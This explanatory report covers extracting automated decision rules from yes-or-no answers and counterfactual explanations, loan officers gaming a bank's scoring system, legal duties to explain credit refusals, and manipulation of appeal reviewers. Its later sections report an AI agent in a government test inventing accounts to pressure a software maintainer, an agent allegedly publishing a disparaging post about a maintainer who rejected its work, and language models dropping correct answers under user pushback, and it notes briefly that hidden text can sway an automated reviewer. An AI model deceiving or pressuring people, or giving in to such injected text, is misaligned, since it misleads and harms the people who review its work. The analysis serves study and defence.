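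Many lines pass through one point, so he still doesn't know the weights. He repeats the search with a at 10 and finds the boundary at savings of 5 thousand. Four extra months therefore make up for three thousand less in savings, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, and the line through the two points is 3a + 4b = 50. He has used 16 applications, including the two that started each search.

More features require more boundary points. A weighted sum of ten features would take ten points and about 60 halvings at this precision. Only ten more halvings per point would make the estimate about a thousand times finer. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed that, for weighted sums in general, the number of yes-or-no answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted.

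### Learning from a single explanation

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a case that would have reversed the decision. Suppose an applicant with 6 months and 5 thousand, who scores 38, asks the lender for one. The lender replies that it would have accepted 7.44 months and 6.92 thousand. She is short by 1.44 months and 1.92 thousand, a ratio of 3 to 4, which matches the weights because the shortest way to reach the threshold is to change each figure in proportion to its weight. Putting the suggested figures into the sum gives the threshold, 3 × 7.44 + 4 × 6.92 = 50, so she has learned from one refusal what the prober learned from 16 applications.

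The result depends on what the lender means by "smallest". If the lender adds up the changes in each feature, changing savings is always most efficient, so it tells her to save 3 thousand more and doesn't ask for longer job tenure. She learns one boundary point, (6, 8), and can infer that a thousand in savings counts for at least as much as a month of tenure, but not how much more. If a second refused applicant, with 10 months and 3 thousand, learns that she needs 5 thousand, they can work out the line together. Advice to change one thing is also easier to follow, so the more helpful explanation here reveals less about the boundary.

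Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove the general version for weighted sums. One counterfactual is enough to recover the rule when the distance formula is differentiable (has no corners), as straight-line distance is. For other formulas, such as the sum of the changes, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a rule with p features. A lender might also build in a safety margin, so that a small dip in savings doesn't undo the applicant's work. Such robust counterfactuals lie beyond the boundary, so a prober who knows the size of the margin also needs the yes-or-no decision on each original case. That decision only shows which side of the boundary the case fell on, which a refused applicant already knows.

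Many real rules are not weighted sums. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of thresholds on single features, such as whether savings exceed 6 thousand. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method that recovers such a tree exactly. The attacker submits a case from the middle of the possible range and asks for the nearest case with a different outcome. The features that differ between the two cases show where a threshold lies. The attacker splits the range there and repeats the process in each part until every part has only one outcome. In tests on income, credit and recidivism data, this method took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method. It also worked on random forests, which combine many trees.

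The worst case takes many more queries. Their number grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature, so two features with ten thresholds each take around 100 queries, and ten features with three each take around 59,000. The attacker must also be able to specify a range and ask for the nearest change within it, which few real explanation services allow and no ordinary refusal letter does.

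Curved boundaries are harder again. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, study the realistic situation in which only refused applicants get explanations. Each nearest change shows the slope of the boundary at one point, and the attacker pieces the curve together from these. For a smooth boundary that bulges outwards from the accepted cases, the share of cases that the copy gets wrong shrinks in proportion to

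n^(−2/(d−1)),

where n is the number of explanations and d the number of features. With three features, twice as many explanations halve the error. With 11 features, it takes 32 times as many.

| Rule | Answer the prober receives | Answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes or no | Grows with the logarithm of the precision (Lowd and Meek) | Approximate |
| Weighted sum | Nearest change, differentiable distance | 1 (Otto and colleagues) | Exact |
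| Weighted sum of p features | Nearest change, other distances | p + 1 (Otto and colleagues) | Exact |
| Weighted sum | Robust nearest change, differentiable distance | 1, plus 1 yes-or-no answer (Otto and colleagues) | Exact |
| Weighted sum of p features | Robust nearest change, other distances | p + 1, plus p + 1 yes-or-no answers (Otto and colleagues) | Exact |
| Decision tree or random forest | Nearest change within a chosen range | At worst, grows with the product of the thresholds per feature (Khouna and colleagues) | Exact |
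| Smooth, outward-curving boundary | Nearest change, refused cases only | Error falls as n^(−2/(d−1)) (Dissanayake and Dutta) | Approximate |

An inexact copy of a model can still be useful. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to use such explanations to copy models. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 explanation-based attacks, reports that their copy of a model predicting income from census data agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries.

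### Explanations that rank features

Decision makers more often give the main reasons for a refusal than the nearest change that would have reversed it, and main reasons seem to help a prober much less. The best evidence is an experiment in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which took apart an existing attack called Autolycus. The attack starts from a few sample cases, alters the features that an explanation marks as important, submits the altered cases and trains a copy of the model on the answers.

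Autolycus uses two common explanation tools. SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. LIME does something similar but also divides each numerical feature into bands, so it might report that savings below 6,000 counted against the applicant. A prober can use the feature ranking and the band edges, here 6,000, to choose the next case to submit. Magara and colleagues tested these separately on six datasets and five model families.

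The rankings did not help the attack on average. Compared with picking features at random, using SHAP's ranking lowered the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, and using LIME's lowered it by 0.64. Results ranged from 15 points worse to 10 points better, and nobody could have predicted which models a ranking would help to copy.

The band edges helped by 6.7 points on average and by 41 in the best case. But by default LIME places them at the quartiles of its reference data, the values that divide the cases into four equal groups. An edge at 6 thousand would therefore show that a quarter of the people in the data had saved less than that, not where the lender's cutoff is. Attackers who calculated the edges from their own sample did just as well, and on some datasets they needed only one example of each outcome.

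Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. Averaged over all the models, its copies agreed with the originals 80.1% of the time, against 76.3% for Autolycus with full explanations. Withholding the band edges reduced Autolycus's agreement on one model from 80.4% to 39.5%, but it did not protect that model from Cutpurse, which reached 91.6%.

These results rest on assumptions that favor the attacker. He has realistic sample data, knows what type of model he is copying, receives a probability with every answer and gets 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest dataset. When his sample covered only about a third of the possible outcomes, the service's band edges became more useful than his own, by 5.4 points. Cutpurse also did worse than Autolycus on purely categorical datasets, and sometimes with only 100 queries. The experiment did not test counterfactual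 explanations, so it doesn't contradict the result that a single counterfactual can reveal a weighted sum. It suggests that a lender gains little secrecy by refusing to name the main reasons for a decision, though people contesting one may need more than a ranking of reasons.

### Probing real procedures

In all these experiments, a program could submit invented cases and get instant answers. Someone applying for a loan or a benefit has one identity, may wait weeks for a reply and cannot choose her figures freely if anyone checks them. If each reply took a week, the prober's 16 applications would take nearly two months even if he ran both searches at once. Applying can also change what he is trying to measure. Dissanayake and Dutta note that applying for credit cards lowers the applicant's credit score. They therefore regard some reconstruction as legitimate, such as when someone uses other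 people's results to estimate her chances before submitting an application that would lower her score.

Probing the decision boundary may take less effort through appeals than through fresh applications, because the file is already open and the reviewer has to reply. An appellant can add one document, see whether the outcome changes and read the reasons. But human reviewers are less consistent than software, which makes the boundary harder to locate.

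Bank employees carried out the best-documented probing of a real credit rule. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered each customer's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. They could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and request a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid. The officers ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application.

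One case from May 2009 looks much like the halving search. An officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the software returned a 12, but the bank required an 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The bank's cut-off was a rating of 14 until the end of 2008, and when it changed, the extra trials moved with it. Under the old cut-off, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 trials and those that first scored 15 averaged 3.23. Under the new one, the jump came between 11 (1.93 trials) and 12 (2.76). Some of the extra trials could have been honest corrections of typing errors, but corrections should not make loans riskier. Among loans that finished exactly at the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two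 trials defaulted within a year, against 7.09% of the rest. At the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives behind this manipulation cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Unlike applicants, the officers got immediate answers and entered the figures themselves. But each officer only had to get one file past the cutoff, which takes far fewer attempts than extracting a model.

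### Pooling results

Techniques that work can spread quickly among people who handle many cases, so each person doesn't have to discover them independently. In March 2008 The Oregonian obtained a memo called "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", about the automated system that JPMorgan Chase used to approve mortgages. The memo advised brokers to enter all of a borrower's pay as base income and to leave out any gifts towards the down payment (Calculated Risk, 2008, *Zippy Cheats & Tricks*). If that failed, brokers could raise the income in steps of $500 until the system approved the loan (*How to Get an “Iffy” loan approved at JPM Chase*, 2008). Chase account representatives had passed the memo to brokers, according to HousingWire's *It’s always the weakest link*. Chase fired an employee who had sent it, and she said that someone else had sent it to her. The bank denied that the memo was official policy.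 Much of the advice was misrepresentation rather than gaming, and none of these reports establishes how many loans were approved this way.

Pooling can also work without a memo or deliberate probing. Otto and colleagues calculate what any collection of past answers reveals about a weighted sum. Suppose a lender refused one member of an online group who had 8 months and 4 thousand, but accepted another who had 6 months and 9 thousand. Losing 2 months and gaining 5 thousand must have raised the score. The same change again gives 4 months and 14 thousand, so the lender must accept that case too. The group can be certain of this without knowing the weights, and every further result widens the range of cases it can predict.

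Explanations speed this up. In the lender example, two applicants who had each learned how much more they needed to save could work out the whole rule by comparing letters, after filing only once each. Pooled results go out of date when the rule changes, and people may misreport them. Oksuz and colleagues also describe attacks that reconstruct the private details behind a person's explanation report, so an applicant who posts her letter may disclose more than she intended.

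### What the defences cost honest appellants

Limiting the number of attempts works best against methods that need hundreds of answers. It does not protect a weighted sum that a single explanation reveals, and it does little against groups whose members each file once. A strict limit would also block ordinary corrections. At the European bank, even applications that first scored exactly at the cut-off, and so had already passed, went through about two trials. An honest appellant whose documents arrive one at a time may also need several attempts. Charging for repeat filings slows probing too, but it is hardest on people with little money.

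Identity checks stop one person from posing as 16 applicants, but 16 real applicants can still share their results. Verifying the figures helps more, because a halving search depends on submitting invented ones. When the bank's officers revised a failed file, the score based on income, expenses, assets and debts improved, while the external credit score and the scores for existing accounts and loans barely moved. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings relied more on account activity that nobody could edit. The drawback is that people who are new to the bank or the country have less of a record to rely on, and those without papers wait longer or drop out.

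A lender can also make its answers coarser, for example by rounding them. For the applicant with 6 months and 5 thousand, the advice of 7.44 months and 6.92 thousand becomes 7 and 7. The suggested changes are now 1 month and 2 thousand, which imply the wrong weights. But 7 months and 7 thousand score only 49, so if she follows the advice, the lender will refuse her again. If the lender rounds up to 8 and 7, she scores 52 and it can keep its promise, but reaching that score takes her 2.8 units of effort instead of 2.4. A group that pools many rounded answers can still narrow down where the line is.

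Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, propose altering only the decisions close to the boundary. The lender might toss a coin for every score between 48 and 52. For an applicant with 6 months in the job, those scores correspond to savings of 7.5 to 8.5 thousand, and a halving search could end anywhere in that range. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average loss in decision quality grows at most in proportion to the width of the band of scores decided this way. In their tests, on artificial data and video recommendations, the defence could make the copies less accurate with a modest loss in decision quality.

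However, the average is the wrong measure for an appeal, because all the harm falls on borderline applicants. Someone with a true score of exactly 50, whom the lender should accept, now has an even chance of refusal. If she appeals, the reviewer can either admit that the decision was random or invent a reason. The method is much better suited to video recommendations than to decisions about benefits.

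Changing the rule periodically makes pooled results out of date, but it didn't stop the bank's officers from finding the new cut-off as easily as the old one. It can also harm people who act on the reasons they received. If the applicant reaches 7.44 months and 6.92 thousand but the lender has since raised the threshold to 55, it refuses her even though she did what it advised. The lender could honour its advice for, say, six months, but then it would have to keep using a rule that others may already have worked out.

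Recording attempts and reviewing the records burdens honest people the least. The bank's official systems deleted every trial but the last. A single risk-management system kept them all, but most officers didn't know this and the bank rarely consulted it. Its records contained signs of manipulation, as loans were more likely to default when the trials had followed one another quickly or when officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts and costs. The bank checked documents at random after lending, but a debt that an officer has left out produces no document to check. It would have done better to select files by their history of trials and look for missing debts. A history of repeated trials justifies only a closer look, since under the stricter standard more than 96% of the loans with over two trials did not default within the year.

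## Reasons that support a challenge without teaching others to game

A refused applicant may ask what was wrong with the decision, or how to get a different one next time. The answer to the second question is usually more useful to people trying to game the system. A decision maker that answers the two questions separately can often support a challenge while disclosing little about its rule.

### Looking back and looking forward

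Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting. Recourse means telling people what to change so that a later application succeeds, on the assumption that the refusal was sound. Contesting means challenging a past decision that the person suspects was wrong. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that someone can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Lyons and colleagues use the word more broadly to include the review procedure. Under the narrower definition, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Overturning the decision may require more information, but the reviewer can look at the full rule without showing it to the applicant.

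Advice about the next application is useful only if it concerns something the person can change, but the best evidence for a challenge is often different and may concern something nobody can change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's system rejects a man called Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A standard counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, might mention only the experience. Kenji needs the fact about race for his challenge, and that fact is useless to a gamer.

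Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are an easy way to support challenges. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so the decision maker can pick those that cause it the least trouble. Ruling out discrimination also takes many of them. A system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two suspect features give three combinations of changes to check, and five give 31.

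Even a relevant counterfactual may mean little to a layperson. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he is told that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so linking them to fatigue is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the explanation only if he knows enough medicine to see that this link does not apply to him.

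Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. Each answer also helps someone reconstruct the model's decision rule, as probing does. Huang and Grote acknowledge this risk and the risk of gaming, but don't settle how much of either is tolerable.

Research on selective disclosure has mostly examined how disclosure affects what people do next. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model in which the decision maker releases information gradually, so that qualified people can pass before unqualified ones learn enough to game the rule. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) develops explanations that improve the decision maker's predictions without leading recipients to make changes that harm them. Neither approach lets a person determine whether an earlier refusal was a mistake.

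### Four levels of evidence

An explanation can reveal that a model is faulty without showing that it got a particular case wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish four levels of contestability, which they judge by the decision maker's own standards.

The weakest reason is "somewhere inaccuracy", where the model's estimate is inaccurate for some case similar to the person's. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and examined one refused applicant. The explanation tool LIME indicated that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That looks wrong, but an inaccurate estimate does not necessarily change anyone's decision.

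The next level is "somewhere contestability", where the model decides some similar case wrongly. The tree refused the same applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It is hard to see how both decisions could be right, but the mistake could be the approval, in which case the refusal stands. The tree was also a deliberately poor model, which classified 68% of test cases correctly in data where 70% of borrowers were good risks.

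At the third level, "epistemic contestability", the decision is wrong given the person's true features. For example, a lender may have attached a court record to the wrong person because two people share a name. If correcting the file reverses the outcome, a lender that trusts its own model has little reason to resist the challenge.

The strongest level is "normative contestability", which applies when the decision gets the underlying fact wrong. For example, a school might accuse a student of cheating on an essay she wrote herself. Its software may have drawn the best conclusion available from the text alone, but her drafts, handwritten notes and version history can still outweigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material overruling evidence. They prove that considering extra evidence would not increase an ideal decision maker's mistakes on average. Real institutions rarely have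 a model that can weigh a student's notes, so somebody has to judge them, and the student has a reason to present them favourably.

Disagreement between models can also support a challenge at the third level. Training involves arbitrary choices, so the same data can produce many equally good models that disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. If she deserves refusal, 30% of the models are wrong about her; otherwise, 70% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues list this as a ground that can justify a reversal, though a 30% chance of error seems a better reason to review a refusal than to overturn it. Reporting the split would also help a prober, because each answer would show him how close he was to being accepted.

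Wrong data and overruling evidence are the most useful of these grounds when gaming is a concern. To use them, a person needs to know what is in the file and roughly what the decision maker considered. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test corrected figures on the model themselves, but the lender could run the corrected file for them.

### What each kind of reason gives away

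| Reason given | Error it can expose | What it offers a gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Data held about the person | Wrong or outdated entries, or somebody else's records | Little about the rule, but it shows what the decision maker has failed to find |
| Legal ground | Use of the wrong provision, or failure to apply an exception | Little, since the law is public |
| Main factors | Reliance on something irrelevant or forbidden | A list of features to work on |
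| Weights | A factor that counts too much or in the wrong direction | The cheapest mix of changes |
| Threshold | A bar that differs from the official one | How far a score has to rise |
| Nearest change | Dependence on something that should not matter, or wrong data if the person already meets the target | A precise target, and sometimes the whole rule |
| Comparable cases | Different treatment of similar people | Successful files to copy |

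The lender from the earlier sections accepts anyone with 3a + 4b ≥ 50, where a is months in the current job and b is savings in thousands. An applicant has been in her job for 10 months and has savings of 5 thousand, so her true score is 50. A clerk records 6 months instead of 10, so the lender calculates a score of 38 and refuses her. If the lender sends her the data it used, she sees the mistake, sends her employment contract and gets the loan. She has learned that with savings of 5 thousand, 10 months is enough and 6 is not, but she still doesn't know either weight or the threshold.

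If the lender had given her the nearest change, she would have learned more about the rule and less about the mistake. Using the wrong file, the lender would tell her it would have accepted 7.44 months and 6.92 thousand in savings. She has more months than that but less in savings, so she can't tell that anything is wrong. If the lender instead told her to save 3 thousand more, she might spend a year saving money she never needed. Huang and Grote make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that the bank should confirm its records with her.

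A drawback of showing people their data is that they will report the errors that hurt them and keep quiet about those that help. Someone who sees that a lender has no record of his car loan learns that he can keep hiding it. The lender can ask for proof of any correction, but it has to find debts missing from its records by other means.

### Principal reasons in American credit notices

American lenders have long had to give the principal reasons for a refusal, which say little about the rule. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

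The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must give its real reasons, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

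The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 10 months in their jobs and 5 thousand in savings, which earns them 30 points for tenure and 20 for savings. A refused applicant with 6 months and the same savings earns 18 and 20, so she falls short only on tenure and the notice lists "length of employment". Yet the smallest single change that would get her the loan is 3 thousand more in savings, since the alternative is 4 more months of employment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace such differences to purpose, since principal reasons are meant to explain what counted against people and counterfactuals to show them how to get a better result.

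Precise advice can also fail when one action changes several features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who raises his income by changing jobs, which resets his length of employment to zero. If the applicant with 6 months in her job took a better-paid one to save faster, her tenure would also reset. On her first day she would need 12.5 thousand in savings, not the 8 thousand the lender told her to aim for.

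Principal reasons are a reasonable compromise for a lender worried about gaming, because they leave out the weights and the threshold. They are much less useful for finding mistakes. "Length of employment" might prompt the applicant with the wrong entry to ask about her file, but she would still not know that it lists 6 months. Lenders may also be tempted to use stock phrases. In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders using AI or complex models not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms when these did not accurately describe the real ones. The CFPB has since archived the circular, but the commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons.

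### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law requires more explanation. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

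An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the logic of the decision. The dispute then turned to what the agency had to disclose. An expert appointed by another Austrian court asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

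The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form that would let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data the system had used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how it used them. A separate part of the same GDPR article gave her the right to check that the data were accurate. If the actual assessment differed from the one the agency had described, the agency had to explain the difference.

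A company cannot withhold all this just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court must do this case by case, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court did not discuss gaming. A lender that wanted to withhold its weights to prevent gaming would probably have to argue that they were a trade secret.

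The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. How much this reveals depends on the wording. A lender reveals one accepted case if it says that 10 months in the job would have been enough, but it may reveal the whole rule if it reports the nearest change in both figures.

### When the data are right and the rule is the problem

Selective reasons are hardest to defend when a person's file is accurate and they object to the rule itself. Freiesleben and colleagues set such complaints aside because their levels take the decision maker's standards as given. Huang and Grote treat defending a whole model as a separate task, which they call justification and assign mainly to experts.

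Some of these complaints require little disclosure of sensitive information. Leofante and colleagues give the example of a bank that penalises career breaks. A parent has a stronger case if she learns that the rule makes no exception for parental leave than if she learns only that her breaks counted against her. The bank can safely tell her about the missing exception, since employment records would expose most people who tried to hide a break. Kenji's complaint about race is also safe to support, although many systems discriminate through stand-ins such as postcodes, which people can change.

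The difficulty comes with weights on figures that people can alter. Suppose a seasonal worker has 3 months in her job and 9 thousand saved. She scores 9 + 36 = 45, and the lender refuses her. Her data are correct, but she thinks the rule penalises people whose work changes with the season. She can offer years of punctual loan payments as overruling evidence, which may win her an exception without changing the rule. She can also ask whether the lender would have accepted her with 10 months in the job. The lender can say yes, because her score would have been 66, and she learns that tenure made the difference without learning its weight.

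She cannot show from this that 3 points a month is too many. She would need the weights, which are what a gamer most wants, and also the repayment records of many other borrowers. A refusal letter that listed the weights would not be enough, because she could not tell from the weights alone whether they were justified.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure should vary with the audience, because applicants, the public and competitors use information differently. Under this approach, the lender could publish its error rates for seasonal workers and, if they were high, let a court or regulator examine the weights. The seasonal worker would then depend on someone else to examine the rule, who would need evidence from many more cases than hers.

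## Winning an appeal by manipulating the reviewer

The lender's software only adds up points, but a reviewer hearing an appeal listens to the applicant's argument and can set the rule aside. Reviewers need this power because no rule can cover every case, such as a seasonal worker with years of punctual payments. But it also means that someone with a weak case can win by persuading one reviewer instead of reaching 50 points.

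He might use forged evidence, an argument that sounds better than it is, pressure or a bribe. In practice, people often combine them.

### Bribes and forged invoices at Amazon

Sellers whom Amazon suspends from its marketplace can appeal, and many hire consultants to help. In 2020, a grand jury in Seattle indicted six people over a scheme to corrupt these appeals. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), said the six had paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. The insiders restored some listings by hand and approved baseless appeals that they had helped write. The products that returned to sale included dietary supplements suspended after safety complaints and electronics flagged as flammable.

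Prosecutors later described two of the consultants discussing a $6,000 bribe to reinstate one seller, and the insider then reinstated the seller, according to EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme*. Across the scheme, reinstated sellers and products earned more than $100 million in revenue. With that much revenue at stake, a suspended seller might pay thousands of dollars for a reversal.

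The insiders also made the forgeries more convincing. One defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, sold counterfeit DVDs and used forged invoices to claim they were genuine. He based the forgeries on real invoices from insiders, as the U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. A reviewer comparing his paperwork with an honest seller's would have seen little difference.

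By September 2023, courts had sentenced all five US-based defendants, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). The sentences ranged from probation with home confinement to Nuhanovic's 20 months in prison. The sixth defendant, a former Amazon support worker in India whom prosecutors accused of recruiting his old colleagues, was still a fugitive. The case took the FBI and tax investigators years, so a platform can't rely on prosecution to protect everyday appeals.

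### Medical certificates in Brazil

Forgers don't need an insider's help if the evidence is easy to imitate. Brazil's social security institute, INSS, lets people claim temporary disability benefit by submitting a medical certificate through Atestmed, without a physical examination. These are first claims rather than appeals, but anyone reviewing an appeal that rests on a certificate faces the same risk of forgery.

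Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outside sources linked AI to a strain on public services. In one, people tried to get a benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. The cases can't be used to estimate how common such fraud is. It also doesn't require AI, since sellers on WhatsApp and Telegram were offering false certificates for 40 reais, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Atestados médicos falsos são vendidos por R$ 40 no WhatsApp* (2026).

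In January 2024, INSS began using AI to check the doctor's name, signature and registration number on each medical certificate, and the address from which the file was sent (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). The AI also compares certificates with millions of others. According to Jornal do Tocantins, this comparison revealed different signatures for the same doctor, which an examiner looking at one file would have missed.

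Checks on paperwork also catch many honest people. In 2023, before the new software, INSS turned down 46% of more than 1.6 million Atestmed claims (at least 736,000) because information was missing or doubtful, and sent the claimants for an examination. Forgery can lead to such a rejection, but so can a busy doctor leaving something out. The examination gave honest claimants a second chance, but they had to wait longer.

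A Brazilian government evaluation suggested specifying what examiners should do when documents show signs of fraud. The government nonetheless extended the document-only route in September 2026 for another 365 days, according to Coimbra (2026), in *INSS amplia prazo de auxílio-doença sem perícia; veja o que muda*.

### Pressure through fake accounts

A reviewer may also give in because several people seem to agree that he is wrong. In July 2026, an AI agent tried this during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, proposed a harmful change to a real open-source program, then invented people to press the maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused.

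A student, Sinan Can Demir, raised the alarm. Two accounts controlled by the agent answered his warning with detailed arguments that he was mistaken. He told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He held firm after asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, which confirmed his suspicions.

AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards. It found harmful or unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and could not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the report concluded that the agent did so to complete a difficult task. AISI re-examined the model's reasons for the attack in October.

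People used the same tactic before AI agents did. Willison's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* recounts a case at F-Droid, an app catalogue, in which unknown accounts urged a maintainer to accept a popular improvement that turned out to contain a security hole.

Fake supporters sway a reviewer because the reviewer counts each one as separate evidence. Suppose the reviewer thinks an independent commenter is twice as likely to support a sound appeal as an unsound one. Three supporters then multiply the odds that the appeal is sound by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the appellant wrote all three comments, they should not change the odds.

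Retaliation can also put pressure on reviewers. In February 2026, an AI agent allegedly published a disparaging post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer who had rejected its submission because his project did not accept work from AI (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh asks what would happen if a future employer's AI system found the post and believed it. A reviewer named on every refusal has reason to worry about this too, but hiding reviewers' names would make it harder for honest appellants to spot a conflict of interest.

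### When the reviewer is a language model

In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. If language models go on to decide appeals, nobody will be able to bribe them, but they may change a decision just because somebody objects to it. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

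In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks. They challenged each answer, for example by asking the model whether it was sure, without offering new evidence. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. Every model's accuracy fell, by an average of 17%.

A good reviewer sometimes has to reverse a decision, so it matters which objections succeed. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to objections to both right and wrong answers on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of all cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%. These shares partly depend on how often the first answer was wrong, so 14.7% is not the chance that a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. Objections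 that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer, which is worrying because almost everyone who appeals cites something.

The way an objection is presented can also affect whether a model accepts it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user made it as a reply than when the models compared both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive, even when the rebuttal's conclusion was wrong. A lender could therefore give the model the reasons for the original decision and the appeal together, without identifying who wrote each, instead of letting the appellant argue with the model.

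There is some evidence of improvement. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that larger models and those trained to reason resisted pressure better. But all of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. A lender should test its own reviewer on settled cases, adding sound objections to some and unsound ones to others.

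An evaluation of the model should consider both how often it accepts sound appeals and how often it accepts unsound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 appeals are sound, and the model accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 46% of the unsound ones, it makes 18 correct reversals and about 37 wrong ones. Cutting the second rate to 5% reduces the wrong reversals to 4. Even a 5% rate can be too high if people may refile. A weak appeal with a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of winning at least once in 20 attempts, if the results are independent. An appellant with access to the same model can also test drafts privately and file only one that succeeds.

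Text hidden in a submission can also sway an automated reviewer without a human reader ever noticing it.

### What the defences cost sound appeals

A defence that blocks bad appeals will usually also block some sound ones. Suppose the lender receives 100 sound appeals. In 60 of them, the applicant sends a new document to correct a fact. In another 20, the applicant sends new documents but asks for an exception to the rule. In the last 20, the applicant sends nothing new and points out that the lender misread its own file. The numbers in the table follow from this invented mix and the assumptions below the table.

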